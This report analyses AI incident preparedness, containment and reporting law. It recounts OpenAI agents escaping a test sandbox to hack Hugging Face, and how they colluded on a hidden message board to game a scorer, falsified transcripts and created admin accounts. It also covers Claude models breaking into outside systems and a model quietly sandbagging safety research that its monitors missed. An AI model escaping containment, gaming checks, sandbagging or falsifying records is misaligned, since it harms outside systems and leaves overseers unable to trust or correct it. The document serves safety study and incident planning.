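Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for the model, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's clearest practical advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

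Repairs of software flaws have lagged far behind their discovery. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to the dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number of repairs "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release details.

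The count was low partly because only 45 days had passed since the announcement. Anthropic explains that the software industry normally keeps a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair becomes available, so that users have time to update. But the count was still low five months into the project, when the security company VulnCheck found 202 confirmed repairs among roughly 26,000 findings. Fewer than one in ten findings had reached the software's maintainers, because people still have to check each finding and coordinate the repair.

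Some of the findings may be false, and the counts probably leave out repairs companies such as Microsoft made to their own products. Even so, the head start was short compared with the work of repairing the flaws. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A developer that plans a similar restriction should pay for people to repair flaws as well as for AI to find them.

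### Testing without the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, extending a rule that had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. A model without a connection can't send a false tip to the police, even if its training has failed and no monitor is watching. Anthropic had concluded that alignment training alone might not prevent unintended actions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

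The decision led Anthropic to drop some public evaluations, move others offline and restrict what Claude could do with its web tools. Public tests of web search normally run on the live internet, so Anthropic now has less evidence of how well Claude searches the web compared with its rivals. It may also have less evidence of how Claude behaves online, although customers' web access has not changed. These changes protect outsiders from Anthropic's tests but could make it harder to find faults that would later affect customers.

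Earlier incidents had also disrupted work at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

Those incidents also show why planners should ask whom a separation protects. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on dedicated machines that had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data but could reach the internet. This protected Anthropic and its customers better than the outside organisations whose systems Claude broke into. Boundaries also need testing. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations for escapes, it found that models had made use of several badly configured test environments, although none of these cases had compromised an outside system.

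### The argument for resilience

Jackson bases the case for such measures on the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. In an interactively complex system, failures can combine in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, with little slack and no easy way to isolate a failed part. Adding safety devices may not help, because they too can interact with other parts in unforeseen ways.

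Power grids and financial markets already have some of these properties, and companies are now adding agents that act quickly and unpredictably. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents", most of them far smaller than a global catastrophe, and argues that prevention alone will not be enough. Perrow's analysis suggests connecting systems less tightly and leaving enough slack for people to notice a fault before it spreads.

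The paper's more unusual claim is that resilience can make a company or country more competitive. Competitiveness in the long run depends on the benefit from AI minus the cost of accidents. In Jackson's illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later but has 5 percent lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader.

How soon the follower catches up depends on how much accidents cost. Suppose AI brings both countries benefits of 100 a year, accidents cost the leader 90 a year, and the follower starts two years late. The leader gains 10 a year and the follower 14.5, so the follower catches up about six and a half years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, the leader gains 80 a year and the follower 81, and the follower catches up 162 years after the leader started. The competitive argument is therefore strong only if accidents cancel much of the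 benefit. Jackson describes the costs of incidents so far as relatively modest.

CrowdStrike's error cost companies worldwide an estimated $13 billion, according to figures Jackson cites, and an AI agent's mistake could spread through customers and suppliers in the same way. A company that limits its own agents also protects the companies connected to it. But it may hesitate to pay for protection if another company's carelessness can still harm it, so Jackson suggests that businesses act together or that governments take the lead.

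Some defences have to exist outside any one company. Jackson recommends that operators of power and communications networks keep the ability to run without AI, and that data centres be able to stop one customer's system without cutting off everyone else. Better preparation for disease outbreaks would help against both natural pathogens and those designed with AI. Many of these measures work before anyone knows whether a person or an AI system caused the problem.

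### What the limits cost, and what they can't undo

Jackson concedes that manual fallbacks are less efficient than AI and cost money to maintain. Suppose a hospital spends €200,000 a year to keep staff practised in working without its AI systems. If a long failure would cost €2 million without that practice and €500,000 with it, the practice saves €1.5 million per failure. It pays for itself if such failures happen more often than once every seven and a half years. Few organisations know how often a new AI system will fail this way, and the budget is easy to cut because the practice shows no benefit in years without a failure.

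Limits also make AI less useful. Jackson acknowledges that some of the most valuable uses depend on the speed and tight coupling that make accidents worse. A rate limit that slows a runaway agent will also slow one defending a network against a fast attack. Organisations can preserve more of AI's usefulness by setting strict limits only on actions that are hard to reverse. For example, the hospital's agent could draft any number of orders but place only 20 an hour.

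The most serious objection is that some harm, such as a patient's death, cannot be repaired. For lethal hazards, a limit can only reduce the number of people exposed or the chance that each of them dies, and it may not protect everyone. An infusion pump's maximum rate, for example, may be safe for an adult but fatal for a small child. Jackson sets aside the possibility of human extinction, from which there would be no recovery, and says the case for resilience is not an argument against prevention.

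A hospital can't justify using an unreliable triage assistant on the grounds that nurses check patients in the waiting room every half hour. The nurses will find many of the people the assistant ranked too low, but they won't save someone who should already have been with a doctor and whose heart stops ten minutes after a normal reading.

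## Responding to an incident and recovering from it

Once an AI system has hurt someone, the organisation responsible has to stop the harm, tell the people affected and put right what it can. Willis and colleagues at RAND marked this stage "not applicable" to AI in their table. They argued that an AI catastrophe could happen in too many undefined ways for recovery planning to be practical.

### Can anyone plan for an undefined catastrophe?

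Much of recovery depends on an incident's effects, which are far fewer than the causes that RAND's argument is about. A cyberattack by AI agents, a faulty AI system that controls the grid and a solar storm could each leave a city without electricity. In all three cases, hospitals need generators, waterworks need power for their pumps, and people need food. A planner can arrange these things without knowing which of the three will happen.

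American law already takes this approach. The U.S. Code requires a strategy for meeting basic needs that works whatever the cause of the catastrophe. Willis and colleagues wrote that general resilience helps against many, and possibly all, of their six hazards. If they are right, at least some recovery planning applies to AI.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), studies cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It finds no agreement on the warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

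These recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment, so they are more about response than recovery. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) treats these two cases separately and distinguishes when planning for the aftermath makes sense from when it doesn't. The table adds a first row for ordinary incidents and uses invented examples.

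| Situation | Example | What planners can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| People can regain control at reasonable cost | A hospital's triage assistant ranks sick patients too low | Ordinary response and recovery |
| Regaining control is extremely costly | An AI system has copied itself to many data centres, and people can stop it only by shutting down networks | Containment, removal of every copy, and recovery from both the incident and the shutdown |
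| Regaining control is impossible | An AI system controls everything people would need to stop it | Nothing for afterwards; only measures that make this situation less likely |

RAND's argument still holds for the last row of the table. If nobody can regain control, a recovery plan is useless, so the work has to be done before an incident. For example, engineers could give power stations a physical shutdown switch that only people can operate. Gruetzemacher hopes that such measures would make recovery possible, though extremely costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

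The argument also partly holds for the middle row, since nobody can estimate how well a society would recover from an event with no precedent. That limits how confident we can be in a plan, but it isn't a reason to go without one. The argument doesn't hold at all for the first row, which includes every publicly known AI incident so far.

### Containing a system that is out of control

Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases again, by whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an *accidental* loss of control, the problem comes from how systems interact, such as when trading agents react to one another faster than anyone can follow. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that people can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Operators can install these now with fairly little political difficulty.

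An adversarial AI system adapts to each countermeasure. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a series of steps that people authorise one at a time. Responders first isolate a few machines, then shut down networks and data centres, and finally cut off electricity. Each step removes something the system needs to operate. Responders must then eliminate the threat before they restore service, because a dormant copy could start the incident again.

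The most drastic steps would kill people, including some who depend on medical equipment at home. Ordering a shutdown does more good than harm only if the harm from the shutdown is less than the harm from the catastrophe multiplied by the probability that the warning is real and by the probability that the shutdown works.

Gruetzemacher claims that preparing for the side effects of containment makes leaders more willing to use it, because a less harmful shutdown is worth ordering on a less certain warning. Suppose a shutdown would kill 1,000 people and has an even chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill a million. Leaders should order it if the warning has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being real. If stocks of food and medicine cut the deaths from the shutdown to 200, the threshold falls to 0.04 percent.

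But a leader who acted on every warning with a 0.2 percent chance of being real would black out the country hundreds of times for each real emergency. So the quality of the warning matters as much as the shutdown plan, but Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification. Nobody has tried the plan in a real emergency, so it is best read as a list of decisions to prepare.

### The steps of a response

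Most incidents call for a response much like the one computer security teams already use. NIST's guide to security incidents, which Gruetzemacher uses as a model, has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. AI incidents can also injure people who have never used the system, so the procedure needs steps for notifying and compensating them.

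1. **Confirm.** A named person decides whether the report is real, within a set time. If the time runs out, everyone treats it as real.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs, settings and model version to somewhere the system can't reach.
3. **Contain.** They apply the narrowest restriction that will reliably stop the harm.
4. **Notify.** They tell people in danger first, then the other organisations that can help, then regulators and the public.
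5. **Investigate.** They look for the fault and for the reason each safeguard missed it.
6. **Restore.** They bring the system back only after removing the cause and testing the repair.
7. **Compensate.** They repair the harm to each person as far as possible, and pay for what they can't repair.
8. **Learn.** They give every change an owner and a date, then test whether it works.

The steps overlap, and some conflict. If a triage assistant is sending heart attack patients to the back of the queue, the senior doctor should switch it off before anyone copies the logs. If the suspected fault has affected only stored records, staff can take ten minutes to save the evidence first. A plan should set the order of steps for each situation, because the people on duty won't have time to debate it.

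An organization that notifies people quickly may have to do so before it is sure who was affected. The hospital may know at midnight that some patients were ranked wrongly, but not find out which ones until Monday. It can phone the patients most likely to be in danger, admit what it doesn't know yet and say when it will call again.

Technical plans can easily leave out compensation. For example, a patient injured in an AI incident needs treatment immediately, but the hospital and the software company may argue for years about who was at fault. Their contract can require one of them to pay promptly and recover the money from the other later. The patient also needs an explanation of what happened, because otherwise they may not know they have a claim.

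Writing such a plan is cheap. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked possible security projects. They placed incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, and sharing information about incidents second for importance. These rankings are opinions, and some of the paper's co-authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

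### Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

Whether a company must report an incident to the authorities depends on how the law defines "incident". Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York's deadline for reporting is 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

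| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk system: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model: death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the model's parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk; or the model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
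| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours |

The EU rules cover a wider range of harm than those in California and New York, including damage to property and rights, but only if the harm has occurred. The deception clause in the California and New York rules can apply before anyone is hurt, unless the deception happened in a test designed to elicit it.

If a triage assistant ranks a stroke patient too low, the provider has ten days to report it under Article 73 if the patient dies, but has nothing to report if a nurse notices the error in time. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as the first purpose of reporting, but regulators will miss many of those patterns if they see only the cases that ended in harm.

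Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so in practice it should start to apply to a triage assistant in December 2027, along with the other rules for those systems. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. According to Zhang and colleagues, a report under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

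### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents escaped through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, then used passwords that other people had left exposed online to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

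Most of what the public knows about the response comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It shows that OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
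| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
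| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |

**Confirmation.** OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert competently and traced it to the right evaluation, but they wrongly judged that the evaluation could continue. The leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the July outage. Staff had seen the agents' behaviour but had no rule for deciding when such behaviour became an emergency. Somani and colleagues had described this gap a year earlier.

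Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI software that sorts the company's security alerts and connected several weak signals. *The agent was cheating on a test*, a blog post by the security vendor Anzenna, adds that the software failed to rate the alert as critical and never called the on-call staff. The intruders had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company's list of repairs includes calling someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which fits Anzenna's account.

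OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that the intruders, who had first got in nine days earlier, were probably its own agents.

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, too many for people to read quickly. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. Any organisation that expects to investigate an attack should choose and test a model it can run itself beforehand.

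According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face later matched the agents' own logs with records from its platform. The platform's records matter because some agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, and an investigator can't be sure what an agent did if the only logs are ones it could alter.

**Containment.** On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' passwords. It then closed the flaws it had found and resumed the evaluations two days later. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had repaired the software but was still giving persistent agents the same kind of task and a similar route out, so a new group of them looked for and found another flaw. Gruetzemacher's advice to remove the threat before relaxing containment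 applies here too, although this incident was far smaller than the ones the framework covers.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained much wider control of OpenAI's research systems. One group used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

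OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, but found another version still running on 29 July. A company can't contain a model quickly unless it has an up-to-date list of every place where the model runs.

OpenAI handled notification and restoration better. It told Hugging Face the day it found the connection and the public the next day. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, advised users to replace their access tokens, and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI started rebuilding the compromised systems, removed the software service from its research environment, and now approves each type of work separately before it resumes.

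### What METR found about the agents

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They worked together to find a way to fool the automatic scorer, and this led to the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

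The agents already had a way to produce the secret codes that would have counted as success. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. METR believes OpenAI never implemented this check. If so, hundreds of agents took part in an attack on another company partly to get around a check that did not exist.

METR also found that agents had falsified about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small ways. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks, so better instructions about the limits of a task might not have helped much.

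The inquiry is good evidence about the agents' behaviour but doesn't cover OpenAI's. By METR's account, OpenAI limited it to events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from then. The limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it says are often unreliable.

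The account of OpenAI's missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is believable, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but outsiders can't tell what OpenAI left out.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new response procedure addresses the hesitation of June and July. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to call someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on tools to stop an evaluation everywhere at once and to end it automatically if nobody answers.

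The most important change is that the new rule requires staff to have a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but a warning is much easier to recognise in old records when you know what followed. The BrowseComp incident in September was a fairer test. OpenAI stopped that run about two and a half hours after the alert, which was faster than in July but much slower than you would expect under a 30-minute rule.

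### Did anyone have to report it?

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was killed or injured, and KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The second point is less certain than the first. The deception clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Some agents falsified their transcripts to hide what they had done, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

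A reporting deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI went public a day after it found the connection, well within the 72-hour and 15-day limits. The nine days before that were the problem, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can't shorten them. A duty to report serious escapes from a test environment, even harmless ones, might have helped more, because it would have required OpenAI to examine the events of May and June more closely.

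### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair and misleading business practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a whole community.

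OpenAI said California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

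The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the changes in practice and the loss of profits are likely to matter more. None of these remedies would directly repay Hugging Face for its investigation and repairs. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

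The existing reports were voluntary, and OpenAI chose what to publish and what METR could examine. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so this one may reveal more about the decisions in June and July. The lawsuit could also make other companies more reluctant to publish their mistakes. METR worried that its own inquiry would have a similar effect, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

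### Anthropic's four break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

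The agents in OpenAI's test had to find a way out, and some falsified their records, whereas Claude had an open connection and false information about where it was. Correct settings would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's agents got around one fix within days. This difference offers little reassurance to people who run critical systems, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the intruder thinks it is real.

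Both companies were slow to notice the break-ins. Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI's announcement, and some of the break-ins it found had gone unnoticed for about three months, compared with nine days at OpenAI. OpenAI's delay was shorter partly because Hugging Face's public announcement gave investigators something to compare with their own evidence.

KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and that silence from other developers didn't mean they had none. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases over the next two months. After any serious incident at another developer, a company should search its own logs for the same problem, as Anthropic did. This is one of the easiest ways to learn from an accident, but it works only if the first company publishes enough detail for others to know what to look for.

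### Government exercises and plans

Governments would have to make decisions quickly during a larger incident, and exercises can show what they would lack. In RAND's "The Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior US national security officials in a crisis involving very advanced AI. In one scenario, a wave of cyberattacks hits the country, and nobody yet knows whether a foreign state or AI systems acting on their own are responsible. Whether officials should threaten another government or ask for its help depends on who is responsible.

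The series can't show how often such a crisis will happen or how well real officials would perform, because the designers choose which problems arise and participants know that nobody will die. It is more useful for finding missing preparations, such as a quick way to identify who or what is behind an attack. OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's announcement to trace that attack to its own agents, even though it had their transcripts. A government without access to a company's records could take much longer.

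The United States, the EU and China have prepared in different ways:

- **United States.** The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed adding AI to the playbooks that agencies follow in cyber incidents. The general strategy for catastrophes would also apply. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which could use them to start a response.
- **European Union.** The main duties fall on companies. Besides reporting incidents, developers that follow the code for general-purpose models estimate when they might build models beyond their highest current risk level, which gives authorities time to prepare.
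- **China.** The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee, issued in September 2025, sort incidents with generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover prevention, monitoring, response, and recovery and reconstruction.

China's guidelines therefore have an entry where RAND wrote "not applicable", but that doesn't show that anyone is ready. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparations for a catastrophe are still underdeveloped. Their proposals focus on testing models and agreeing on safeguards in advance. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes.

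## Judging whether the measures together are enough

Even if every row of the table has an entry, people may still be badly protected, because the measures may work too slowly or all fail for the same reason. Before approving a triage assistant, a hospital's board should ask how long a fault would go on harming patients and how often a fault would get past every safeguard.

### How long a fault does harm

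If a fault does harm at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to correct) + harm that cannot be undone

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until someone notices it. Decision time runs from then until a person with authority orders a correction, and correction time lasts until the correction works everywhere. A separate term covers damage that a faster response can't reduce because it is complete as soon as it happens, such as a leak of patient records. An assessor should count each harm only once.

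In an invented example, a fault in the triage assistant delays care for one seriously ill patient every eight hours. The hospital takes 60 hours to detect the fault, 12 to decide what to do and 24 to correct it.

| Improvement | Hours of exposure | Patients wrongly delayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 12 |
| Halve the detection time | 66 | 8.3 |
| Halve the decision time | 90 | 11.3 |
| Halve the correction time | 84 | 10.5 |
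| Halve the rate, with better checks in the waiting room | 96 | 6 |

Halving the detection time saves 30 hours and halving the correction time saves 12, so this hospital should improve its monitoring before it improves its rollback. Halving the rate helps even more, because it protects patients for all 96 hours, including the 60 before anyone knows about the fault.

Real incidents differ widely in how much of the delay comes before detection and how much comes after. In OpenAI's BrowseComp incident, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it, and nearly all the delay came after that, according to times quoted in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026). Detection took at most 15 minutes, so halving that time would have saved less than eight minutes. At Anthropic, detection accounted for nearly all the delay, since one of its four break-ins happened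 in January 2026 and the company found it in August.

Average detection times can also be misleading. If a hospital detects nine out of ten faults in 12 hours each but takes 492 hours to detect the tenth, its average is 60 hours. Halving the time for the nine easy faults would cut the average by about five hours, while halving it for the hard one would cut it by almost 25. An assessor should therefore ask about the slowest cases rather than the typical one.

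The formula also assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate, which is wrong for a fault that spreads. If the harm per hour doubles every day, cutting the detection time from 60 to 30 hours reduces the total harm by 62 percent, compared with 31 percent at a steady rate. Containment can lower the rate before the full correction is ready, as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt did.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

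Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three safeguards miss 30, 20 and 10 percent of failures. If the misses are independent, the share of failures that gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Now suppose that one failure in twenty defeats all three safeguards at once. This is a common-cause failure, like the stale database entry that may have misled everyone who checked the target at Minab. All of these failures get through, as do 0.6 percent of the remaining 95 percent, so the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006, or about 5.6 percent. This is about nine times the first estimate.

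| Arrangement | Failures that get past everything |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.6% |
| The same three, but one failure in twenty defeats them all | 5.6% |
| Add a fourth that misses only 10% of ordinary failures but has the same weakness | 5.1% |
| Instead, add a fourth that misses half of all failures but doesn't have the weakness | 2.8% |

A mediocre safeguard can therefore be worth more than an excellent one if it fails for different reasons.

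An organisation can look for shared weaknesses by planting test failures and recording which safeguards miss each one. If one safeguard misses 30 percent of 200 planted failures and another independently misses 20 percent, about 12 failures should get past both. If 30 get past both, the safeguards probably share a weakness. The test can't reveal weaknesses to kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

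A stricter approach starts from a safety goal, such as Ziosi and colleagues' example, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". To apply it, an assessor can assume that one thing the hospital relies on, such as the patient database, has failed, and cross out every measure that depends on it. If no remaining measure would protect the patient, the hospital hasn't met the goal, even if its table lists many measures.

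### Causes that safeguards share

A monitor built on the model it watches may miss wrong actions that the model itself didn't recognise as wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so the search depended less on Claude's judgement. The search found the four known incidents again, but that doesn't show how well it would find unfamiliar kinds.

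Tests and monitors can also fail together when a model understands how people are checking it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes such awareness could weaken both its behavioural tests and its confidence that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. This awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

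Two safeguards may also rely on the same evidence. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model quietly doing poor work on safety research, but that in most of those sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so and the company's monitors did not flag it. Safeguards also share a dependence on logs, and Rein argues that organisations should treat the systems that record and display an AI's actions as critical to security.

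A supplier's mistake can also defeat several safeguards at once. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that one outside partner had built. The configuration error behind them removed the network barrier. The instructions still described an offline simulation, which gave the model a reason to be less careful.

The same thing can happen if one team runs every check. A team that believes its test environment is offline has no reason to build a monitor for internet access, or to rehearse what to do if an agent gets out. Asking a different team to plant the test failures is an easy way to challenge such beliefs.

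### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risks from the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model. One risk is that a model acting against people's intentions might contribute to a catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research, hiding a back door in code or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

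thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how the argument works. Anthropic divides misalignment into types. For each type it considers the probability that it exists, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. It supports its estimates with eight claims, the first of which is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", such as carrying out complex plans without revealing them in their written reasoning.

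Anthropic acknowledges that if the first claim were false, many of the others would fail too. The argument itself therefore has a common cause of failure. Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to manipulate.

METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. For a similar review in 2025, METR had also asked follow-up questions and received further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

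METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities can be sound, but it stops holding as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a reason to expect that soon, because it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models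 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

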